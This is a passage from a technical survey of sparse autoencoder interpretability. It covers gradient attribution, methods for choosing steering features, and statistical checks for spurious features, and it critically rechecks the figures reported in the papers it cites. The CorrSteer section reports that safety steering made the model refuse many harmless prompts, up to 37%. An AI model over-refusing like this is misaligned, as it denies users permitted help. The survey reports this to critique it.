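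The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant as the activation falls to zero. This assumption fails when the output is saturated. Suppose $m$ is a probability that depends on the activation as $m = 1/(1 + e^{-(2f-1)})$. At $f = 3$ the probability is 0.993 and the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.013, so the estimated effect of ablation is −0.04. The true effect is −0.72, because the probability drops to 0.27 without the feature. Using the logit as the metric would fix this case, but the layers between the feature and the output are also nonlinear, so the estimate is generally less reliable for large activations and for early layers.

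Integrated gradients reduce the error by measuring the slope at several points between zero and the current activation and averaging:

$$\Delta m_i \approx -f_i\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} m(\mathbf{h}_k), \qquad \mathbf{h}_k = \mathbf{h} - (1-\alpha_k)f_i\mathbf{d}_i,$$

where the fractions $\alpha_k$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the example, three points at $f$ = 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 have slopes of 0.50, 0.21 and 0.04. Their average gives an estimate of −0.75, close to the true −0.72. Doing this separately for each feature would bring back the original cost, so it is common to scale down all the features of a layer together. That takes only $N$ backward passes, but each result is then the feature's share of a joint effect and may differ from what ablating it alone would do.

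Neither method accounts for redundancy. If two features carry the same information and the model needs only one of them, removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so both look irrelevant. Exact ablation of one feature at a time has the same problem.

### GradSAE and Sparse Feature Circuits

In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned the first-order estimate into a ranking method, GradSAE. They define a feature's influence as the output with the feature minus the output without it, so a positive score means that the feature supports the answer. This sign convention is the opposite of the one for $\Delta m_i$. They average each feature's score over the tokens of the prompt and keep only the features with positive scores.

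They tested it on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, with the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 9. They used only questions the model answered correctly, removed the top features for each question, and counted how often the model still gave exactly the right answer. For comparison, they repeated this with the features ranked by mean activation.

| Features removed | Top by mean activation | Top by GradSAE |
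|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| Half the number active on the last token | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Removing features from the bottom of either ranking left at least 98% of the answers correct. So mean activation is enough to find features that don't matter, and the gradient mainly helps find the few that do.

The second experiment relied on SQuAD having several questions about each passage. The team replaced the top features for one question with the top features from another question about the same passage. If these features carried the other question, the model should answer that one instead. It did so at most 8.0% of the time with GradSAE and 4.6% with mean activation, both with ten features, and less often with more features. Shu and colleagues take this as evidence that influential features are better for steering. That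 comparison seems right, but the low rates also show that a feature whose removal ruins an answer usually can't produce a different one.

Sam Marks and colleagues used attribution on a larger scale in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025). They compare prompts that differ in one respect, such as "the teacher" and "the teachers", and their metric is the model's preference for a singular or plural verb. They estimate the effect of changing a feature's activation to $f_i'$, its value on the other prompt, rather than to zero. The estimate becomes $(f_i' - f_i)(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} m)$. Features that are equally active on both prompts therefore get an estimate of zero, even if the model needs them to write English in general. The team also estimates how features in earlier layers affect those in later ones. The result is a circuit, a graph of the features involved in one behaviour.

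SHIFT, a method from the same paper, uses these rankings to repair a classifier. It addresses the case Marks described in the discussion of linear probes, where gender and profession always go together in the labelled biographies. The team trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, and used its output as the metric. Attribution then identified a short list of features that the classifier depended on. A person read texts that activate each feature and marked the features unrelated to profession, such as those for female pronouns. Ablating the marked features made the classifier rely far less on gender, without anyone having to label biographies of female professors or male nurses. Retraining the classifier with the ablations in place improved it further.

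The attribution step makes this practical, since a person can read a few dozen features but not a whole dictionary. SHIFT still depends on correct human judgement and on the list being complete. Feature absorption could make the list incomplete, because a feature for one woman's name may carry some of the gender signal but have too small an average effect to be included.

### Input scores and output scores

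A gradient estimates how small changes to a feature's current activation would affect the model's output. Steering often increases the activation by much larger amounts, and does so on texts where the feature would normally be inactive. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* therefore tests features by amplifying them.

The paper first translates each feature into tokens with the logit lens. This technique treats the feature's decoder direction as if it were the model's final hidden state and finds which tokens it would predict. The 20 tokens with the highest values describe the feature. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also in this list. For example, a feature that responds to "hair" and has "hair" in its list has a high input score.

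For the output score, the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," while the feature's activation is raised by ten times the strongest activation on that prompt. Let $p$ be the probability of the highest-ranked token from the feature's list, $r$ its rank in the model's prediction and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. Then

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p.$$

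The prompt is neutral, so $P_{\text{normal}}$ is close to zero, and one forward pass per feature is enough. The rank hardly matters in practice. With Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, even rank 1,000 reduces the score by only 0.4%. The output score is essentially the probability that the model outputs a word associated with the feature when that feature is amplified.

The team scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the middle layers. Liu and Deng did not find a clear division between early and late layers in Gemma 2, but they used a different measure. Gemma 2 also uses the same token table for input and output, which may contribute to the high input scores because it makes input tokens readable with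 the logit lens in early layers. The input score might work less well on models with separate tables.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Feature 9508 in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately did nothing useful, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying feature 8827 in layer 22, which has an output score of 0.81, made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess. Even features that scored high on both tended to produce words that follow the concept. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

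To test the output score, the team steered with each feature and counted how many of its 20 listed tokens appeared in each continuation of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with output scores of at least 0.9. Depth doesn't explain the whole increase, since late-layer features averaged about 0.8 before filtering. But the test is partly circular, because the output score picks features that make their listed tokens more likely, and the test counts those same tokens.

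### SAE steering against simple baselines

AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues released in 2025, is a more independent test. A language model gives each steered answer 0 to 2 points each for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with 1, 2 and 2 points scores 1.5. An answer with 0 points on any of the three, such as one that only repeats the word "hair", scores 0.

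The benchmark compares SAEs with several other methods. Prompting just asks the model to include the concept. DiffMean adds the difference between average hidden states on texts with and without the concept. ReFT-r1 learns a direction from examples, and LoRA and LoReFT train small additions to the model's weights or hidden states. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* sets its own SAE results beside the published scores for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B:

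| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| DiffMean | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, published AxBench score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, new run without filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, new run, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

In the published results, SAE features scored lowest at both layers. With the filter, they beat DiffMean at both layers and ReFT-r1 at layer 31, but still scored only about half as high as prompting.

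The paper describes the gain as two- to threefold, which is true relative to the published scores. But the new run scored much higher than the published one even without the filter. The team suggests that the new run may have drawn different instructions, or that the judge is unstable. Within the new run, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. The other methods might also have scored higher in a new run, so their comparison with the filtered features is uncertain. The paper says the filtered features reached 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20, but that figure compares them with LoRA. They reached 87% of the score of ReFT-r1, which scored higher than LoRA.

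Another problem is that filtering out a feature removes its concept from the test, because AxBench pairs each concept with one SAE feature. The other methods were tested on the full set of concepts. Even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the randomly sampled features. The filter is useful for someone who can choose among several features for a concept, or who wants to know in advance that steering will fail, but it doesn't provide a better feature when a concept's only one has a low output score.

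### Interpretability and steering

People often choose steering features by reading their descriptions, assuming that features with a clear meaning also steer well. To test a version of this assumption, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained 90 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-3B, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity.

The team measured interpretability by having a language model write a description of each feature from 15 passages, then use that description to guess which of 14 new passages activated the feature. The interpretability score is the share of correct guesses. The team measured steering with the AxBench score on 100 features per SAE.

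The rank correlation between the two was 0.298 (Kendall's $\tau_b$), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. This means that in a randomly chosen pair of the SAEs, the more interpretable one also steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, and it disappeared among the densest. These comparisons are between whole dictionaries, so they don't show whether the more interpretable features within one dictionary are better for steering.

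The team suspected that features with no steering effect were obscuring the relation, and proposed a new score to filter them out, the change in token confidence. Like the output score, it amplifies one feature on a neutral prompt, but it looks only at how certain the model's next-token prediction is:

$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_{(j)}, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k(p^{\text{steered}}) - C_k(p^{\text{normal}}),$$

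where $p_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest probability. A lower $C_k$ means a more confident prediction, despite the name. The experiments use $k = 1$, so only the most likely token counts. If its probability is normally 0.20 and a feature raises it to 0.90, $\Delta C_1$ is −1.50. If the feature lowers it to 0.02, $\Delta C_1$ is +2.30. Both are large changes, and the method selects features with large changes in either direction.

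The average steering scores were:

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

This method works better than the output score, which is a little surprising because the method doesn't account for which tokens become more likely. A feature that made the model output "the" with near certainty would pass. The concept therefore has to come from the feature's description.

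Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score. The averages in the table give smaller improvements, about 41%, 37% and 13%. The higher figure may come from averaging the percentage gains of individual SAEs, since a few low starting scores can raise that average sharply. The team also tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which probably inflates the result somewhat, although they used subsets of the same size for the output score.

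The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain in steering score from selection was −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. The abstract describes this as the relation between interpretability and usefulness disappearing among the best steering features. But the team measured the correlation with the gain, not with the steering score after selection. An interpretable SAE that already steered well had less room to improve, so the result doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant to the final score.

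### CorrSteer

The output score and the change in token confidence test a feature on one neutral prompt, whatever the task. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) instead uses the model's successes on the task to choose features. The method has three stages.

1. *Correlate.* The model answers a set of examples, and each answer gets a score for correctness or another desired outcome, such as refusing a harmful request. For each feature, the method computes the Pearson correlation between this score and the feature's activation on the tokens that the model generates. For longer answers, it uses the maximum over tokens. Only positively correlated features remain.
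2. *Set the coefficients.* The steering strength $c_i$ of a selected feature is its average activation over the successful answers. During generation, the method adds $\sum_i c_i\mathbf{d}_i$ to the hidden state, beginning at the last token of the prompt.
3. *Validate by intervention.* The model answers validation examples with the steering applied, and the method drops features that don't improve the results.

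The first stage ranks features using labels that describe the model's answers rather than its input texts. Taking activations from generated tokens also seems to help in itself, since three competing methods all improved when the team adapted them to do the same.

CorrSteer comes in three variants. CorrSteer-S uses the single best feature from any layer, CorrSteer-A uses the best feature from every layer, and CorrSteer-P starts from the features of CorrSteer-A and prunes them by validation. On Gemma 2 2B, the results for the last two, in percent, were:

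| Task | No steering | CorrSteer-A | CorrSteer-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 52.2 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
| BBQ (questions on social bias, ambiguous cases) | 59.5 | 62.1 | 66.0 |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 46.6 | 73.8 | 66.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 54.4 | 40.3 | 53.1 |

The paper presents validation as the step that separates causes from correlations. But the main gains it reports, 3.3 points on MMLU and 27.1 on HarmBench, come from CorrSteer-A, which doesn't use validation to prune features. Pruning clearly helped on BBQ, where it kept 7 of 25 features, and it avoided most of the damage on GSM8K. CorrSteer-A's GSM8K results had a standard deviation of 24 points across runs. Cho and colleagues explain that solving a problem in several steps needs different steering at each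 step, while CorrSteer applies the same vector throughout.

They also measure side effects as the share of changed answers that went from right to wrong. On MMLU, CorrSteer-A changed 879 answers, 21% of them from right to wrong. Fine-tuning reached about the same accuracy but changed 2,724 answers, 41% of them from right to wrong. CorrSteer-A's smaller side effects are an advantage for a user who wants to leave most of the model's behaviour alone.

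Selecting features by correlation may not be essential. Selecting them by mutual information scored 55.0% on MMLU and 64.8% on BBQ, which was worse than CorrSteer-A on one benchmark and better on the other. Most differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

MMLU accuracy fell to 6.2% in a control experiment with shuffled labels and to 6.3% in one with randomly chosen features. The paper calls this near chance, but guessing among four options gives 25%. Presumably the steered model mostly stopped naming a valid option. The controls therefore show that bad steering breaks the model, so outperforming them is only weak evidence for the selected features.

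The MMLU gain may also come mostly from better-formatted answers. In one run, forcing the unsteered model to choose A, B, C or D raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 55.4%, while CorrSteer-A reached 56.3%. The team objects that most of the gain remains when they remove features for punctuation and code and steer only with features for subjects such as medicine and mathematics. But that version averaged 55.1%, no better than forcing a valid answer.

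Steering for safety also appears to make the model refuse more harmless requests. The paper says that the model still rarely does so, but in its own test of different steering strengths, the default strength raised refusals of harmful requests from 46% to 60% and refusals of safe prompts from 2% to 22%. At 1.5 times the default, refusals of harmful requests did not rise further, but refusals of safe prompts reached 37%. At double strength, the model collapsed and refused hardly anything.

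### Adding neighbours and pruning paths

Methods that select many features usually score each one separately and take the top $k$. Two papers from 2026 argue that this produces a poor set, but they propose opposite remedies.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* tested four such rankings, including difference of means and mutual information, for values of $k$ from 100 to 1,500. As $k$ increased, steering improved quickly at first and then levelled off or got worse. The paper also tested 32 sets that each combined the top 50 features with 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these sets beat the top 100, but that alone isn't strong evidence, since the best of 32 draws would often win by luck.

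A comparison with linear probes suggests that the rankings miss some relevant features. Most low-ranked features pointed in a very different direction from the probe for the desired behaviour, but a few were closely aligned with it. The team attributes these exceptions to feature splitting, where a concept is split across several features, and one gets a high score while another, which is active less often, gets a low one.

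Their remedy, NIFS, doesn't need the probe. It goes down the original ranking, adding each feature to a core set along with its neighbours, the features whose decoder directions are most similar to it. It stops when it has $k$ features. NIFS gives neighbours less weight than core features by multiplying each neighbour's average activation by its cosine similarity with the closest core feature. If a neighbour has an average activation of 2 and a similarity of 0.7, the method steers with a strength of 1.4. The neighbours must come from a pool somewhat larger than the top $k$, so NIFS still can't select a feature with a very low score.

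NIFS improved results in all 24 combinations of two models, four rankings and three tasks, typically by about one percentage point and at most by 4.5, for detoxification in Llama 2 7B. The consistency of these gains is more convincing evidence for NIFS than their size. On conflicts between a text and the model's own knowledge, Gemma 2 2B did slightly better with a plain difference of average hidden states (60.3%) than with any SAE method, even after NIFS (at most 60.1%).

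*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) addresses the same kind of conflict. The model reads a passage with the correct answer replaced, and the aim is to make it answer from the passage instead of from memory. The usual method selects features by mutual information, often more than 50 in one layer. In Gemma 2 9B, steering with some of these features individually worked better than steering with the full set. The most useful feature in layer 30 was far down the mutual information ranking.

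They suspect that the weaker features are often by-products. An early feature may activate both a feature that matters and several that don't, and all of them then correlate with the behaviour. Their method, key path identification, looks for the features on which the others converge:

- Steer with each candidate feature separately on a few examples. In the feature's own layer and in each later layer, record the five features whose activations rise most.
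- Draw an arrow from the steered feature to every feature recorded for it, and rank the features by how many arrows they receive.
- Among the top-ranked features, find the one that steers best on its own. Its layer becomes the key layer.
- Steer with the top-ranked features of the key layer and the layers before it.

Later layers naturally receive more arrows, so the method also tests the steering effect rather than relying on the count alone. The arrows were highly consistent whether the team used 10 or 200 examples, so the first step needs little data.

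In Gemma 2 9B, the method kept only eight features, which worked better together than any one of them did alone. Zhang and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 18% over the best method that steers with many features. The model had originally answered the test questions from memory, so the result measures how well steering changes wrong answers. In a separate check on questions without a conflict, the side effects were similar to or smaller than those of the larger selection.

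The two findings are compatible. NIFS changes which features are selected but not how many, while key path identification makes the list much shorter. Both suggest that a feature's own correlation with the behaviour poorly predicts what it adds to a set. Key path identification does more to address this because it measures how the features affect one another, but it requires a separate steering run for every candidate.

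### Predicting how hard a feature is to steer

Even with the right feature, the user has to find a suitable steering strength, usually by trying several. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, asked whether the decoder directions alone can predict the strength a feature needs. They define it as

$$\alpha^*(f) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha, f) - B(0) \ge 0.10\},$$

where $B$ is the share of 100 safety-related prompts that the model refuses. So $\alpha^*$ is the smallest strength that raises refusals by ten percentage points. They tried eight positive strengths between 0.25 and 20.

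The best predictor of how much steering strength a feature needed was usually neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between the feature's decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbours. Features with denser neighbourhoods needed less strength. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between density and required strength was −0.55. This is probably because steering a feature also moves the hidden state along similar directions. If a neighbour has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the steered feature, steering with strength 4 also shifts the state by 2 along the neighbour's direction. When the neighbours also promote refusal, the effects add up. Consistent with this, the neighbours of easy-to-steer features were on average 3.4 times as aligned with the refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features.

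The prediction takes little compute and helps rank features, but it gives almost no information about the actual strength of their effects. The correlation was between −0.29 and −0.55 in most tests on Gemma 2, but it vanished in layer 24 of the 2B model, close to the output. It was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, between −0.16 and −0.27 for density and a related measure. In Qwen3-8B, the correlation was positive across all features and close to zero among those that responded to steering at all.

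The study also covers only refusal, and only features that had already passed a label-based ranking and a test of their effect on the output. A dense neighbourhood may not predict anything useful for an arbitrary feature, because its neighbours could promote something else. For the same reason, the features that are easiest to steer might also have the most side effects. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects.

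## Checking that the selected features are what they seem

A feature can rank highly for a task and still have little to do with it. When a dictionary has thousands of features, some match the labels by chance. Others respond to words that usually accompany the property being labeled, and some appear in one dictionary but not in another trained on the same model. A feature can pass the test for one of these problems and fail another, so it's worth running all three tests.

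### Matches by chance

Suppose someone tests 16,000 features against a label and keeps every feature with a p-value below 0.01. An unrelated feature passes 1% of the time, so about 160 features will pass even if none is related to the label. If 100 features are related to it and all of them pass, the list will have about 260 features, over 60% of which passed by chance.

Taking only the top of the ranking helps less than one might expect. With 200 labelled texts, the best of 16,000 unrelated features will typically have a correlation of about 0.28 with the label, slightly higher than that of feature B in the film-review example. (This assumes that the features are active on a fair share of the texts. In a real dictionary, many features won't be active on any of the 200, so they can't pass.)

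A feature that matches the labels only by chance will score much lower on new texts. The simplest check is to rank the features on half of the labelled texts and test the selected ones on the other half. Of 160 chance matches, fewer than two should pass again at p = 0.01. However, ranking with half as many examples will miss more of the real but weaker features.

Another option is to use all the texts and control the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false features among those selected. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $qk/m$, where $m$ is the number of features and $q$ is the chosen rate. With 16,000 features and $q = 0.1$, selecting 100 features requires the hundredth p-value to be at most 0.000625. But the procedure accepts any feature correlated with the label, even one correlated only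 because it tends to be active alongside a more informative feature.

### Model-X knockoffs

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this second problem with Model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that tests whether a feature helps predict the label when all the other features are also available. The method has three steps.

1. *Make a synthetic copy of every feature.* The copies are made without using the labels. They must have the same statistical relationships to one another and to the other features as the originals do, so that swapping any feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution unchanged.
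2. *Compare each feature with its copy.* An L1-penalised logistic regression predicts the label from the originals and the copies together. If feature $j$ gets the weight $w_j$ and its copy gets $\tilde w_j$, the difference statistic is $W_j = |w_j| - |\tilde w_j|$.
3. *Choose a threshold.* For a useless feature, the copy is as likely as the original to get the larger weight, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with $W_j \le -t$ therefore estimates how many useless features have $W_j \ge t$. The method takes the smallest $t$ for which

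$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

and selects every feature with $W_j \ge t$.

If 50 features have a $W_j$ of at least 0.2 and 4 have a $W_j$ of −0.2 or lower, the ratio is (1 + 4)/50, just low enough for a rate of 0.1. Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method at this rate selects either no features or at least ten, so it is a poor fit when only a few features are relevant, as with the language features that Wong and colleagues found.

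Enkhbayar tested the method on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The SAE had 32,768 features, but estimating how features vary together requires more texts than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 with the highest average activation. At a false discovery rate of 0.1, the method selected 129 of them. If the guarantee holds, about 13 of the 129 would be false discoveries on average, though a single run can have more.

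The guarantee depends on good copies, which are hard to make for SAE features. Nobody knows the exact distribution of the activations, so Enkhbayar used a Gaussian surrogate. It estimates the features' means and covariances and generates each copy as a weighted mix of the real features plus Gaussian noise. Real SAE activations are never negative and are mostly zero. Feature 26371, for example, had the third-highest $W_j$ and was active on only 5% of the texts. The added noise makes its copy nonzero on practically every text, and probably negative on many of them.

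This matters because the threshold assumes that a useless feature's $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the regression tends to give larger weights to features with a few high values than to noisy copies, useless features will have a positive $W_j$ more often. The count of negative values will then underestimate the number of false selections, and their true rate could be well above 0.1. The bias could also go the other way. Enkhbayar did not test this, and describes it inconsistently, mentioning the Gaussian surrogate in the abstract but claiming control "regardless of the underlying distribution" in the introduction. One could check by inventing labels that depend on a few known features and counting how many others the method selects.

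Knockoffs limit false selections but not misses, so they don't support the paper's conclusion that 75% of the tested features carry no information about sentiment. Some of the 383 rejected features may be relevant but too weak to pass, or may duplicate others. The initial cut to 512 features ignores the labels, so it doesn't break the guarantee, but it discards rare features, such as one active on a single word. The paper reports only one run, and another would probably select a somewhat different set because the knockoff copies contain random noise.

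### Surface cues

Testing on new texts from the same source can't reveal every false match. For example, the question-mark feature that Smith and colleagues noticed would have done just as well on more of the same data. The sign of this problem is activation that follows particular words or formatting. To test for it, the user has to change the wording and the property separately.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, did this for features that appear to represent reasoning. They compared texts containing step-by-step reasoning with ordinary text, mostly from the web, and ranked features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two group means divided by the within-group standard deviation. They kept the top 100 features in each of 22 configurations (combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset).

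The team found the tokens in the reasoning texts on which each feature was most active. They inserted three of that feature's tokens into ordinary texts, at the beginning, spread throughout, or in place of random words. They also tried inserting two- or three-token phrases, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them. Adding "wait" to an unrelated passage doesn't make it an example of reasoning, so a genuine reasoning feature should barely react. The team classified each feature by its largest reaction to any insertion. The table shows how many of the top 100 features fell into each class in four of the configurations, all using the same set of mathematics problems.

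| Model and layer | Large effect | Medium | Small | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 17 | 54 | 10 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |

Across all 22 configurations, 45% to 90% of the features responded, but this counts small effects ($d$ of at least 0.2). In the fourteen main configurations, 23 to 66 of the 100 features showed large effects ($d$ of at least 0.8). Taking the largest response over several insertion methods also makes it easier for a feature to count as responding.

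The team then examined 248 features that had not responded. They used Gemini 3 Pro to guess what pattern each feature detects, write texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrase reasoning texts to remove the pattern. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature to more than half of the feature's maximum on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. After up to ten rounds per feature, none of the 248 was judged a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

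This is a very demanding test, since a feature could classify most naturally occurring texts correctly and still fail on a few texts designed to cause errors. The results are good evidence that a highly ranked feature isn't necessarily a reasoning feature. They are weaker evidence that these features contain no information about reasoning, which Ma and colleagues don't claim. Their conclusion covers only single features selected by comparing activations. A feature could respond partly to cues and partly to reasoning, or the model could represent reasoning across many features or nonlinearly.

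The team also steered Gemma 3 12B with three of the top features. Accuracy on two difficult benchmarks stayed the same or fell, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6%. The team treats this as a side result, because amplifying a feature for a word like "wait" can change how a model writes, and even its score, even if the feature doesn't represent reasoning.

### Why sparsity favours cues

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this problem. Suppose the hidden state for a piece of reasoning is

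$$\mathbf{h} = a\mathbf{v}_1 + b\mathbf{g},$$

where $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue word, and $\mathbf{g}$ is everything that varies between different ways of expressing the same reasoning, spread over many other directions. When the decoder directions are perpendicular and have unit length, an L1 penalty again shrinks each coordinate by $\lambda/2$, and it sets anything smaller to zero.

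When $a = b = 1$ and $\mathbf{g}$ is spread randomly over 100 directions, a typical coordinate of $\mathbf{g}$ is about 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue drops from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. About 95% of the other coordinates become zero, and together they keep only about 1% of theirs. The code therefore represents almost nothing except the cue, even though the two parts started out equally large. Unlike feature absorption, this effect doesn't require one concept to be a special case of another.

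Ma and colleagues assume in their model that each way of expressing the reasoning contributes only a little to any one direction. If some aspect of reasoning had a strong direction of its own, an SAE could represent it as easily as the cue. They present the calculation as motivation for their experiments, not as proof that reasoning features can't exist.

### SAEs that encode whole passages

One response is to change what the SAE reconstructs. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the average hidden state $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ of a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. Like mean pooling, this favours content present throughout the passage over single words.

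They compared three versions. Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average it receives. Cross-Chunk receives the average $\boldsymbol{\mu}_A$ of one chunk and predicts the average $\boldsymbol{\mu}_B$ of a neighbouring one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{A \to B} = \|\boldsymbol{\mu}_B - \hat{\mathbf{y}}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_A)\|_2^2.$$

It also learns to predict in the other direction. The language model processes the two chunks separately, so $\boldsymbol{\mu}_A$ contains no information copied from the second chunk. Features for a shared topic help with the prediction, while features for one passage's exact wording usually don't. Joint-Chunk does both tasks and uses half its dictionary for the second one.

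The team trained all three on Qwen3.5-9B, along with two token-level SAEs, BatchTopK and Temporal. Temporal adds a loss that makes the codes of neighbouring tokens more similar. A language model judged that 34.8% of randomly sampled Mean-Chunk features represented a concept that no surface pattern could explain, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK. Cross-Chunk was best at finding another passage from the same document when the two passages had few words in common. It ranked the right passage in the top five of 749 candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for Temporal.

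The closest comparison with the study of reasoning features is a test on five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, which means changing a plan after meeting an obstacle. A language model wrote 500 passages of each kind. The team used 400 of them to choose one feature per dictionary and set its detection threshold so that it responded to at most 5% of ordinary documents. For each of the other 100 passages, a language model wrote one version with the same kind of reasoning but no cue words, and another with the cue words but not the reasoning.

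With the cue words removed, Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature detected 66% of the passages, while both token-level features detected under 5%. On the original passages, Temporal had the highest recall of all the SAEs, averaged over the five kinds of reasoning. A user who tested only on the original passages would therefore have chosen Temporal, which depends heavily on its cue words.

The 66% doesn't show that Mean-Chunk is that much better in general. The rewriting instructions called for removing words that had activated the token-level features, so those features were likely to score low. Wang and colleagues reasonably argue that real examples of reasoning often lack such words, but they did not remove the words that matter most to Mean-Chunk. The comparison also covers only one feature per dictionary and 100 passages, all written by a language model.

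The scores over all five kinds of reasoning are less impressive. Each score averages the share of cue-free passages that a feature detects and the share of cue-only passages that it correctly ignores, so a detector that never responded would score 50%. Three versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, BatchTopK scored 46.6%, and Temporal scored 25.9%.

Some of the difference also comes from pooling. The token-level detectors use max pooling, so one cue word is enough to trigger them. When the team averaged BatchTopK's activations over 128-token chunks and reset the threshold, its backtracking feature's false-positive rate on the cue-only passages fell by 24 percentage points, but its detection rate on the original passages fell by 31 points. Someone with an already trained token-level dictionary could therefore reduce false positives by changing the pooling, but recall would drop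 considerably.

### Dependence on the dictionary

A feature may also depend on the seed, the number that sets the random values from which its SAE's training starts. SAEs trained on the same hidden states with different seeds can learn substantially different features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the hidden state and to make the model's predictions. The others have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns. The paper also warns that automatic descriptions can sound plausible even for features that don't recur, so checking whether a feature recurs requires a second SAE trained with a different seed.

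*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses two tests of whether a feature recurs in another dictionary. The looser test compares decoder directions and counts a feature as recurring if its absolute cosine similarity with any feature in the other dictionary is above 0.7, so several features can share one counterpart. The stricter test uses Hungarian matching to find the best one-to-one pairing, once for encoder vectors and once for decoder vectors. It counts a pair only if both pairings agree and both similarities are above 0.7. The stricter test suits a selected feature better because it compares both of the feature's vectors.

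For a given task, the user can run the same ranking in both dictionaries and count how many selected features have a counterpart that was also selected. Feature splitting can lower this count harmlessly. If a feature's direction in one dictionary is the sum of three perpendicular, equally long directions in the other, its similarity with each is only 0.58, and it counts as unmatched. So it also helps to check whether the two selections give the same answers on the same texts. If they do, the classifier is probably sound even though its individual features aren't reproducible.

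Matching features can still differ in how much the model's output depends on them. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to one word and its variants, because it is easy to tell when two dictionaries have a feature for the same word. In Gemma 2 2B, they found 474 pairs of such features, with one feature in each pair from Gemma Scope and the other from a BatchTopK dictionary from the research community. They ablated each feature and counted the later layers in which the ablation disturbed the model's developing prediction. A pair agreed if their counts differed by at most two layers.

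| Type of token | Pairs | Different tokens | Pairs that agree |
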